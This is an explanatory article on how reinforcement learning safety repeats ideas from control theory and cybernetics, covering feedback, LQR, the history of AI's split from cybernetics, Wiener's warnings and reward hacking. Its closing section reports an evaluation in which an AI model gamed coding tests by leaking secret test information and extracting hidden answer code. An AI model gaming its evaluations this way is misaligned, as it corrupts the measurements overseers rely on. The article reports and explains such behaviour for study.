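# Control theory and cybernetics ideas rediscovered in reinforcement learning safety

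## What control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers each study

Control theory, a branch of engineering and applied mathematics, studies how to steer a system by measuring what it does and acting on the measurements. Thermostats and autopilots work this way. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers used it to build AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, and engineers also use it to train robots and language models. Since the 1940s, control engineers have worked on machines that crash or overheat when a controller relies on an inaccurate model of them. Reinforcement learning researchers began to treat safety as a separate subject only around 2010, and a number of control theorists think that much of their work since then repeats earlier results from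 control theory.

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, animals and societies, with feedback as its central idea. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. According to the online notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), it has since largely been absorbed into other sciences. Some safety researchers use "control" in a different sense in the term "AI control", which refers to safeguards against a model they do not trust.

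### The shared vocabulary

Both fields study a system that changes over time and that someone can influence. Control engineers call this system the plant, and it can be an aircraft, a market or a language model. Its state is the set of numbers that affect what it does next. A pendulum's state, for example, is its angle and speed. An action is anything the controller can do to the plant at a given moment, such as applying a torque, and a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Each step has a cost, which control engineers try to keep small. Reinforcement learning researchers use a reward instead, which is the cost with its sign reversed, and try to make it large.

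| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| environment | plant | the system under control |
| agent | controller | whatever chooses the actions |
| state *s* | state *x* | the numbers that matter for what happens next |
| action *a* | control input *u* | what the controller does at one step |
| policy | control law, feedback law | the rule from state to action |
| reward | negative of the stage cost | the score for one step |
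| value | negative of the cost-to-go | the expected total score from a state onwards |
| exploration | excitation, probing | acting in order to learn about the plant |
| learning a model of the environment | system identification | estimating the plant from data |

Textbooks and surveys have printed lists of this kind for years. *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017), *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) each contain one, which suggests that readers in both fields still need them. The two vocabularies have already merged in places. For example, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms.

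Some rows of the table match less closely than others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) equates the agent's action with the plant's input, but calls the relation between the two kinds of state "subtler". In a factory, the engineer often has only a few sensor readings, so the learning algorithm's "state" is a list of recent readings and inputs, which may not fully determine the condition of the plant.

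The fields also describe uncertainty differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning researchers describe the next state by a probability distribution, while control engineers usually write a definite rule plus a disturbance. This choice matters because a probability distribution lends itself to maximising the average outcome, while a disturbance of bounded size lends itself to analysing the worst case. *The driver and the engineer* (2020) draws roughly this contrast between reinforcement learning and robust control (design for a whole set of possible plants).

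### Feedback on a plant with one number

Take a plant whose state is a single number *x*, say the gap between a temperature and its target. The engineer's model of it is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Without any action, the gap grows by a fifth at every step, from 10 to 12 to 14.4, so the plant is unstable. Under the policy u = −0.7x, the controller measures the gap and pushes back in proportion to it. Substituting gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the gap halves at every step, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 and on towards zero. This is a closed loop, because each action depends on the measured result of earlier ones. The loop is stable if the state stays near the target after a small push, and asymptotically stable if the state also returns to the target, as it does here.

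The engineer can also use the model to compute in advance the actions the policy would take (−7, −3.5, −1.75 and so on, each half the last), then apply them without observing the plant. This is open-loop control. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the two methods produce identical trajectories.

Suppose the true coefficient is 1.4. This difference between the model and the real plant, called model mismatch, does little harm to the closed loop. The factor becomes 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, so the gap still shrinks, from 10 to 7 to 4.9, and is below 0.3 after ten steps. With the actions planned in advance, the gap goes from 10 to 7, 6.3, 7.1, 9.0 and 12.2, and passes 64 after ten steps, because the planned actions keep shrinking on schedule even when the gap does not. Even with a perfect model, an unforeseen push of size 1 grows to about 6 within ten steps under the open-loop plan,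 whereas the closed loop shrinks it to about a thousandth.

The feedback policy u = −0.7x stabilises this plant only if the true coefficient is between −0.3 and 1.7. At 1.8 the closed-loop factor is 1.1, so the gap grows even though the controller measures it accurately at every step.

Reinforcement learning policies normally take the current state as their input, so a trained agent and its environment form a closed loop too. Shamma (2020) concludes in *Feedback Control Perspectives on Learning* that the known trade-offs and limits of feedback systems also apply to learning systems. For example, Vernade and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, with a standard learning algorithm and then froze its policy. Partway through deployment, they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. Performance fell sharply, even though the policy received the state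 at every step. In another version, the learned policy set target angles for the joints, and an adaptive controller underneath retuned itself to restore the joints' old response. This version coped with the change, but the robot was so nonlinear that they had to alter the adaptive method in a way that gave up its theoretical guarantees.

The last basic term is exploration, which here means disturbing the plant on purpose to learn about it. This is necessary because a plant that a good controller holds at rest yields almost no information. If x and u both stay at zero, the data are consistent with a coefficient of 1.2, 1.4 or any other value. Control engineers discuss this problem in terms of persistent excitation, and learning researchers in terms of the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Both mean that gathering information can conflict with performing the task. Vernade and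 colleagues point out that many adaptive controllers regulate their plant well without identifying it fully, since they learn only as much as the task requires.

### The linear quadratic regulator

The standard test case for both fields extends this example to several numbers and adds a cost. It is the problem of the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR:

minimise E[ Σ ( x(t)ᵀQx(t) + u(t)ᵀRu(t) ) ] subject to x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + e(t)

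Here *x* and *u* are lists of numbers, the matrices A and B describe the plant, *e* is random noise, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over the steps up to some horizon. The designer chooses Q, which sets the penalty for being away from the target, and R, which sets the penalty for acting. When A and B are known, textbook algebra gives the exact answer, and over a long horizon the best policy is u = −Kx for a fixed matrix K. The gain of 0.7 above is the LQR answer for the coefficient 1.2 with Q = 0.56 and R = 1.

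LQR is a good benchmark for learning algorithms because it has an exact solution. A researcher can withhold A and B from an algorithm, let it experiment, and measure how far its policy falls short of the optimum and how much data it used. Control engineers also value LQR because, as Vernade and colleagues explain, the optimal cost-to-go falls along every trajectory (leaving noise aside), so the calculation that gives the optimal policy also proves that the loop is stable.

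When the model is wrong, a controller can still be stable without being optimal. If the true coefficient is 1.4, the best gain for the same weights is about 0.9, and keeping the gain at 0.7 leaves the objective about 13 per cent above its minimum. Someone trained in control will first notice that the loop still settles, while someone trained in reinforcement learning will want to eliminate the excess.

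Vernade and colleagues trace this difference in priorities to where each field did its work. Reinforcement learning researchers developed their methods in simulators, which allow millions of trials without real crashes, and they judge a method by its benchmark scores. Control engineers worked on physical plants, considered optimality desirable but not essential, and expected a proof of stability before calling a result valuable. Many control problems have no reward at all. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* separates two kinds of control problem. In regulation and tracking, the plant must follow a reference, and stability is the main issue. In optimal control, where reinforcement learning belongs, the aim is to maximise or minimise some measure of the plant's behaviour.

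### The complaint

Some repetition is to be expected between fields that share so much, but critics say reinforcement learning has repeated control theory on a large scale, especially in work on safety. They point to safe exploration, robustness and constrained learning. Safe exploration means letting an agent try unfamiliar actions without damaging itself or its surroundings. Robustness means performing acceptably when conditions differ from those of training. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, has a section on each of these two topics. Constrained learning means pursuing reward while keeping some other quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. All three topics have counterparts in control theory that are decades older.

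*Control has met learning* (Krstic, 2021) makes the complaint from the side of adaptive control, the study of controllers that adjust themselves to the unknown system they control. Krstic writes that, after six decades, the field has either overcome many of the difficulties of combining feedback with online learning or understood them to be insurmountable, and that its results form a "checklist" for newer methods. The insurmountable difficulties are the stronger part of the complaint, because a researcher who does not know an impossibility result can work for years on a problem with no solution. However, Krstic has built his career in adaptive control, and his summary is too broad to show which learning papers repeated which theorems.

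Benjamin Recht, a Berkeley researcher who has published in both fields, is harder to discount because his criticism covers his own work. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) defined the subject and added that a control engineer would call it "precisely the scope of control theory". In *What We've Learned to Control*, Recht (2020) looked back on his group's work on LQR with an unknown plant. The group had found that, given enough data, the best approach is to estimate the model and then act as if the estimate were true, as practitioners had done since the mid-1960s. The proof needed new mathematics, but he wrote that it "merely showed" that this practice was already about as good as possible.

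Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, makes the related argument that AI alignment research uses too little formal control theory and, as a result, produces findings about particular models that are hard to generalise. This could be true even if nobody had reinvented ideas from control theory.

Control theorists did not necessarily have the answers ready. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht (2026) is as hard on optimal control as on AI, writing that beyond LQR, any optimal control problem of reasonable complexity is intractable and fragile to model mismatch. Learning researchers were also aware of the older field. *Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Control*, a section of a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, calls adaptive control "a much more mature discipline" and explains that its results depend on smooth dynamics and a model of known structure. A general verdict on the complaint is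 therefore of little use, and the ideas have to be compared one at a time.

### Import, rediscovery and common descent

A newer idea can match an older one through import, meaning that researchers knowingly adopted the older idea and cited it. One example is model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short run of actions from the current state, applies the first, and plans again. Control engineers developed it, and *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records its adoption by reinforcement learning researchers. Import now also happens through a series of conference sessions meant to combine the two fields, in which Schoellig and colleagues count 182 papers since 2016.

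Researchers rediscover an idea when they arrive at it without knowing of the earlier work. For example, according to Vernade and colleagues, the control and statistics communities independently found "optimism in the face of uncertainty", the rule that an agent should treat poorly explored actions as if they were promising.

Common descent means that both fields inherited an idea from one source. The clearest case is dynamic programming, which finds the best policy using a recursion in which the value of a state is the reward available now plus the value of the next state. Vernade and colleagues call it the common cornerstone of reinforcement learning and optimal control.

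The first step in telling import, rediscovery and common descent apart is to compare the mathematics, because two ideas that sound alike may not match. The dynamic programming recursions in the two fields do match, since swapping reward for cost turns one into the other. But one would expect identical equations in all three cases, so the rest of the evidence has to come from history.

Citations are the most direct evidence of whether researchers knew the earlier control work, but they need interpretation. In its discussion of keeping exploration within safe bounds, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remarks that the idea "seems related to H-infinity control", a method of robust control. This rules out complete ignorance of the control work, but the paper only notes a resemblance and does not borrow the method. Where citations are missing, a researcher's training can help. In *From Learning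 and Control to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2019) lists four graduate courses that changed his thinking, all from MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, a centre of control research. Given that background, rediscovery is not a plausible explanation for his work on LQR.

Dates can rule out borrowing in one direction, but they depend on what counts as a field's beginning. Dual control, the control engineers' theory of acting and learning at once, dates from around 1960. Vernade and colleagues trace reinforcement learning as a field to an algorithm of the 1980s, which would have left plenty of time to borrow from dual control. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, has reinforcement learning starting at about the same time as dual control, which makes the two look like related fields that developed in parallel.

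A missing citation is hard to interpret. Researchers do not cite what everyone knows, so an idea they inherited can look like one they rediscovered. The notebook entry on cybernetics originally said that the useful ideas about feedback had become common knowledge in the fields that needed them. In 2021 its author added a note calling that belief "overly optimistic".

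## How artificial intelligence and cybernetics separated in the 1950s

In the early 1950s, researchers who studied feedback and those who hoped to build intelligent machines went to the same conferences and knew each other's work. By the mid-1960s, the two groups had different names for their fields, different departments and different funding sources. If learning researchers later overlooked results from control theory, this separation is an obvious possible cause.

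### Wiener's circle

Cybernetics grew out of a problem in gunnery. At the start of the Second World War, an anti-aircraft shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height, and by then a fighter had flown about two miles. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) describes how Wiener worked at MIT on a predictor, a machine that would estimate an aircraft's future position statistically from its recent path. In 1943 Wiener, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth argued that feedback can give a machine a purpose. That year, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts argued that networks of simplified neurons, each acting as a switch, could carry out any logical operation.

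These two papers supplied much of the agenda for the Macy conferences, which ran from 1946 to 1953. The conferences brought together mathematicians, engineers, psychologists, and anthropologists such as Margaret Mead. Wiener's *Cybernetics* came out midway through the series and became a best-seller.

Early computers were also tied to cybernetics. The mathematician John von Neumann, who gave the opening talk at the first Macy conference, had called the logic elements in his 1945 computer design "neurons", according to *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI.

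### Why McCarthy chose a new name

In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician newly arrived at Dartmouth College, proposed a 1956 summer project on "artificial intelligence". Claude Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester co-signed the proposal. They asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that most participants came for short periods and did no real joint work. Only two groups had results from running programs: Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw, who had automated proofs in logic, and Arthur Samuel, whose program learned to play checkers. Mitchell argues in *Symbols versus Cybernetics* that the meeting's main effect was to separate the new field from several related efforts.

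McCarthy explained the name "artificial intelligence" twice, both times about thirty years after he chose it. In 1987 he recalled that he and Shannon had collected papers on machines and thought, and that Shannon had insisted on the modest title *Automata Studies*. Many of the papers struck McCarthy as pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast". This account does not mention cybernetics. A year or two later, in a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that one reason for the name was "to escape association with" cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

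The two explanations are compatible, since McCarthy called the escape from cybernetics only one of his reasons. However, he warned that his 1987 account rested on memory alone, and in the review he told historians to read the old proposals and grant files. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) draws on unpublished archives and describes the relationships among the three subjects in the 1950s as complex.

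The two fields shared people, which supports Kline's account. Shannon had demonstrated a maze-solving mechanical mouse at a Macy conference. McCarthy remembered Oliver Selfridge, one of the youngest members of Wiener's circle, as one of the signers of the Dartmouth proposal. Von Neumann and the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, later known for his theorems on regulation, both wrote for *Automata Studies*, which the notebook entry *Cybernetics* lists among the movement's primary sources. McCarthy therefore still belonged to the cybernetics community when he chose a new name for his field, though he was trying to leave it.

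### Signals and symbols

The two fields differed intellectually over what kind of system a theory of intelligence should describe. Cyberneticians described a system by continuous quantities, such as voltages or temperatures, and explained its behaviour by feedback among them, whereas AI researchers described it by symbols and the program that rearranged them. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, for example, searched for a proof in a branching tree of possible steps, using rules of thumb to discard unpromising branches. It has no obvious counterpart to the controller described earlier, which pushes back in proportion to a temperature gap, because an unfinished proof has no such gap to measure.

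McCarthy thought the real novelty was programming. In his review he wrote that Wiener, McCulloch, Ashby and even von Neumann had not seen that the way to achieve machine intelligence was to write programs rather than build special machines. Alan Turing had made the point in 1950, but when McCarthy later asked a panel of pioneers whether they had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, none had.

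Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, lists several further disagreements that came to line up with this one:

| Question | AI researchers | Cyberneticians and pattern-recognition researchers |
|---|---|---|
| How to describe the system | symbols and programs | continuous quantities |
| Which task to study first | solving problems, such as proofs and games | recognising patterns, such as letters and speech |
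| Which science to follow | psychology | neurophysiology |
| What to build | machines that perform a task | machines that learn |
| How to compute | one step at a time | in parallel networks |

Newell attributes only the first and third positions in the right-hand column to cybernetics proper before the mid-1950s. Researchers combined the answers in many ways until about 1965, when the two sides had largely separated. In 1971 the organisers of the main international AI conference decided to refuse papers on pure pattern recognition, which Newell says only confirmed the existing separation.

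Newell calls himself a partisan in this history, and the neat oppositions he draws favor the side that won. Minsky, for instance, does not fit them neatly, because he had experimented with neural networks before he turned to symbols. *Conjoined Twins* also reports a citation study in which work on neural networks was more prominent than work on symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell far behind only in the 1970s and 1980s. The Dartmouth meeting therefore began a separation that took at least ten years and left learning, the subject of reinforcement learning, on the side that AI researchers were abandoning.

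### Money, departments and a quarrel

AI researchers had better patrons than cyberneticians did. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had new money to spend, and J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who ran its computing office, considered AI relevant to military problems. McCarthy believed the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to persuade committees of physicists, mathematicians or electrical engineers. Wiener, by contrast, had refused all government and military contracts after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

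University departments then entrenched the division. Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon both established computer science departments in 1965, and both had strong AI groups. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were AI researchers. According to Newell, the people who thought in continuous systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, where many control engineers already worked. Students interested in intelligent machines could now complete a degree without taking a course on feedback.

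In 1951 cybernetics lost its leader to a private quarrel when Wiener broke off all contact with McCulloch and Pitts, just as McCulloch gave up a permanent professorship in Illinois to lead a group at MIT. Malapi-Nelson follows two of Wiener's biographers, who trace the break to his wife, Margaret, who told him that young men in McCulloch's circle had seduced their daughter. Jerome Lettvin, a member of that circle, was convinced that she had contrived the break, but he learned of the accusation only ten years later, from Rosenblueth. This explanation depends on second-hand memories, but the damage is not in doubt. Pitts burned his doctoral research on three-dimensional neural networks, and Selfridge later said that the loss of contact with Wiener had wrecked cybernetics. The break happened five years before the Dartmouth workshop and had nothing to do with symbols or computers.

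### Whether AI researchers pushed cybernetics out

The anthropologist Genevieve Bell claims that ideas were lost when the term "artificial intelligence" replaced "cybernetics". In *Why we need a cybernetic future*, she says these included feedback and the practice of studying technology, people and ecology as a single system. Communications of the ACM partly supports her claim, reporting that AI's leaders in the 1960s set firm boundaries to keep out topics inherited from cybernetics. But her point about feedback can apply only to AI, since control engineers continued to use feedback every day.

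In Malapi-Nelson's view, classical cybernetics was over by 1954, and Wiener and von Neumann had both left the Macy conferences by 1951. He says these dates do not fit the common account, in which AI researchers absorbed the funding and Minsky and Seymour Papert ended the rival approach with their 1969 book on the limits of the perceptron, a simple neural network. He suspects that cybernetics failed because of its own theory, as Ashby and von Neumann had broadened the idea of a machine so much that the project was no longer coherent.

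Others think that cybernetics was absorbed into its successors. Kline's book *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015) follows the movement into the 1970s, and *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*, a review of it, summarises his chronology as a craze in the 1950s and a decline in the 1960s. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline*, Kline thinks cybernetics suffered partly from its own success, because words such as "feedback" and "information" passed into everyday speech. He adds that its associations with science fiction and the counterculture put some scholars off. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, counts AI among the fields that cybernetics produced. Minsky's recollections fit this only partly, because he told McCarthy that McCulloch and Pitts had influenced him but Wiener and von Neumann had not.

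Much of this disagreement comes from using "cybernetics" to mean both Wiener's group and the wider movement. Wiener's group had broken up before Dartmouth, so AI researchers cannot have pushed it out. The wider movement lasted longer, and AI researchers' hold on funding and departments could well have hastened its decline. Control engineering neither broke up nor declined. It had its own mathematics and industrial customers, and it did not depend on the reputation of cybernetics. AI's separation from control theory therefore has to be judged on its own evidence, and reinforcement learning provides the best test.

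### How reinforcement learning descends from optimal control

Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. Newell and Simon were also working there, and Dreyfus (1991) recounts that by 1955 they had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including objects in the real world. For a time, AI researchers called their subject "heuristic programming", which Newell links to names such as dynamic programming.

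Reinforcement learning took longer to connect with Bellman's work. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook history, which *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020) reproduces, follows two main threads. One was trial-and-error learning, which began in the psychology of animal learning. The other was optimal control, which mostly involved no learning. The two remained largely independent until researchers joined them in modern reinforcement learning.

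Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, shows how they fit together. Let Q(x, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *x* and acts optimally afterwards. Bellman's recursion says that

Q(x, a) = E[ r + γ max_b Q(x′, b) ]

where *r* is the immediate reward, *x′* is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An engineer who knows the probabilities of each next state can calculate this average and solve for Q. Watkins's learner does not know them. It acts once, observes what happens, and moves its estimate a fraction β of the way towards the result:

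Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + γ max_b Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a) ]

Suppose the current estimate is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 6, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The new observation gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14. With enough repetitions, the samples bring the estimate close to the average that the engineer would have calculated.

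Sutton, Barto and Ronald Williams explained reinforcement learning to control engineers at the American Control Conference in 1991. Their 1992 paper, *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, describes reinforcement learning methods as a synthesis of dynamic programming and stochastic approximation, the technique of estimating a quantity from noisy samples. "Direct" means that the learner finds its control rule without first estimating a model of the system it controls. Most adaptive methods for optimal control problems in the engineering literature were indirect. They estimated a model and then recalculated the best policy from it at every step, which took far more computation.

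Their references show that they knew the older field. They cite work on the adaptive control of Markov chains from 1974, 1979 and 1982, and a 1970 chapter by two control engineers with "reinforcement learning control" in its title. Their earlier papers had appeared in *Biological Cybernetics* and in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics*, so journals of the supposedly defunct movement had already published reinforcement learning research. Sutton also used dynamic programming as the theoretical basis for Dyna, his 1990 design for agents that learn and plan at the same time.

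Control theorists also helped close the divide in dynamic programming. In *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis of MIT set out the mathematics of combining Bellman's recursion with neural networks and other approximations. Barto's encyclopedia-style survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, refers readers who want a more mathematical treatment to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's book.

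### What the common source left out

Two fields can share a source and still lose touch, as operations research and AI did. Operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics, also relied on dynamic programming, and in the late 1950s its researchers worked on management problems alongside AI researchers. Simon, whom Mirowski (2003) quotes in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, recalled that the two fields separated after about 1960. Whole generations then trained in one without learning the techniques of the other.

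Learning and control researchers also developed similar methods independently. Sutton, Barto and Williams acknowledge that the method closest to Q-learning came from two control researchers, Jalali and Ferguson, who presented it at a control conference in 1989, the year of Watkins's thesis. The two communities met separately then. Joint conferences now make such duplication less likely.

The two fields also expected different kinds of proof. In the early 1990s, Bradtke could find few proofs that reinforcement learning methods based on dynamic programming converge, and those covered only systems with a finite number of states. Sutton and his co-authors admitted that nobody yet knew how far the guarantees extended when a learner used an approximation, such as a neural network, instead of a table of values. For these learners, they pointed to good results in simulation.

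Control engineers usually asked about stability, which concerns what the plant does while the learning is still going on, and even a complete proof of convergence would not have answered that question. Watkins proved that the learner's estimates approach the right values if it keeps trying every action in every state. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* calls this a weak condition, because any algorithm that solves the problem would have to meet it. On a physical plant the condition is severe, because the learner would have to try even the actions that destroy the plant.

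Sutton, Barto and Williams wrote that the great majority of adaptive control methods dealt with regulation and tracking, the problems on which most stability work was done. They added that optimal control had recently received less attention because it was harder and, in many applications, gave less reliable controllers. Reinforcement learning thus took its mathematics from optimal control, the branch of control theory that engineers were using less. A reinforcement learning researcher could know Bellman's work thoroughly and still have to work out independently how to keep an unfamiliar system stable.

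## Wiener's warnings about machine goals, and reward hacking

A stability proof shows that a plant will settle at its target, but it takes the target as given. In the last fifteen years of his life, Norbert Wiener wrote repeatedly about machines with the wrong target. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, quotes a 1949 draft article in which he predicted that machines would do what people ask, not what people ought to ask. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared a machine that learns and makes decisions to a genie, which is not obliged to decide as its owner would. He developed the argument in the *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) and the short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964).

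These works combine three logically independent claims: that a machine pursues its stated purpose literally, that it may act too fast for anyone to intervene, and that, if it learns, its designer may stop understanding what it is doing.

### Literal-minded machines

Wiener retells "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a couple use a magic talisman to wish for £200. A man from their son's factory then tells them that their son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200. Wiener expected automation to be as literal as the talisman, especially when the machine could learn.

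Wiener's main example was nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so the military would have to use a war game. He warned that if the rules for winning the game do not reflect what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices national survival.

The two examples go wrong in different ways. The couple get the £200 they wanted, but the harm falls on something the wish did not mention. In the war game, points stand in for the country's interests, and the machine can collect the points while ruining the country. Dario Amodei and colleagues drew a similar distinction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They used "negative side effects" for harm to things the objective leaves out, as when a cleaning robot knocks over a vase in its way. They used "reward hacking" for scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's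 purpose. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes.

Wiener also proposed a test that a machine could hack. He suggested checking a pair of translating machines by having one translate an English text into Danish and the other translate it back, then asking an English speaker whether the result matched the original. Two machines that simply copied the English would pass. Wiener presented the test as necessary but not sufficient for judging a translation good, and he doubted that linguists could write adequate rules for good translation. He preferred to have an expert translator criticize the machine's work and teach it through exercises. Developers now train language models in a similar way, using people's ratings of the models' answers.

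### Speed and loss of understanding

Wiener thought people could avoid disaster even after choosing a purpose badly. They usually get what they want through feedback, he wrote, because they compare intermediate results with their expectations and can turn back in time. He thought the danger was much greater when the feedback runs entirely inside a machine that nobody can inspect until the end. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that regulated itself by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle for taking over. Failsafe devices did not reassure him, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

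A person who can turn a machine off also needs to know when to do so. Wiener compared the human overseer to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. If a machine processes its data faster than people can follow, they may find out too late that they should have turned it off.

The one-number plant described earlier shows that delay alone can cause failure, even with a perfect model and the right target. Suppose the controller applies its usual policy, u = −0.7x, to readings that are two steps old:

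x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t−2)

After a sudden push of 10, the gap grows to 14.4, swings to about −19, then to about 28, and the swings keep widening. Wiener thought this kind of trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster.

Wiener's evidence for the loss of understanding came from game-playing programs, especially Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM. As he describes them, these programs score every legal move by adding up weighted features of the resulting position, then play the highest-scoring move. A program that learns also reviews its past games and changes the weights to favour positions that led to wins.

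In Wiener's example, the weights for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces might be 10, 3 and 2, or they might be 9, 4 and 4. A move that gains two units of command scores 20 with the first set of weights and 18 with the second. A move that gains one unit of command, one of mobility and two pieces scores 17 with the first set and 21 with the second, so changing the weights changes which move the program plays. The programmer chose the features and wrote the rule for adjusting the weights, but did not choose the move. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers.

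### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 that a machine is not a genie and has no will (Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the passage). He wrote that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from these by rules the programmer specified. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel added that AI was neither a myth nor a threat to man.

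Samuel was right that his program had no will, but Wiener's main argument does not depend on machines having one. The talisman in the story is dangerous because it grants the wish exactly as worded. Wiener had written in a 1952 paper that machines endanger people not through any independent will but as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981) quoted this remark in draft comments on that paper and agreed with it, though he still called Wiener's later concern with automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

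The objection is stronger against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, and imagined clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters. Those slaves had purposes of their own, and he gave no reason to expect a checkers program to acquire any.

Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone put it in is weaker. Wiener granted that it is true in one sense, since the designer wrote the program. But if Samuel had foreseen all of his checkers program's habits, he should have beaten it easily, and for a considerable period he lost to it rather consistently. He was no checkers expert and could win again after a little more instruction, so the episode shows that a program can be ahead of its programmer for a while, not that the loss of control is permanent. For a machine that acts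 quickly and irreversibly, even a short time may be enough to do harm.

Samuel conceded much of the rest of Wiener's argument by allowing for subsidiary intentions. In the war game, the policy of sacrificing the nation for points follows from a goal the programmers specified, by a procedure they wrote. If Samuel is right, the programmers are to blame for the result, but they still have no way to foresee it.

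### Value alignment and reward hacking

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, openly borrowed Wiener's argument rather than rediscovering it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Russell wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, opens with Wiener's warning that we had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. They call this the value alignment problem. Russell later used Wiener's phrase as the title of an essay.

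But Russell disagrees with Wiener about the remedy. Wiener advised being quite sure of the purpose before starting a machine that nobody can stop. Russell doubts that anyone can be that sure, and proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want. In the 2016 paper, a person and a robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot does better by learning from what the person does.

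Amodei and colleagues treated reward hacking as an engineering problem with several causes. One was Goodhart's law, a rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Another was that an agent's reward comes from a sensor or a piece of software in the same world as the agent, so the agent might tamper with it. Wiener's examples don't include this kind of tampering. His game-playing machine pursues only victory "according to the rules", and no move in the game can alter the score sheet.

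Safety researchers have since defined such behaviour precisely enough to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is how long people need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

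METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same supporting software. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

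| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | estimate beyond the tasks' reliable range |

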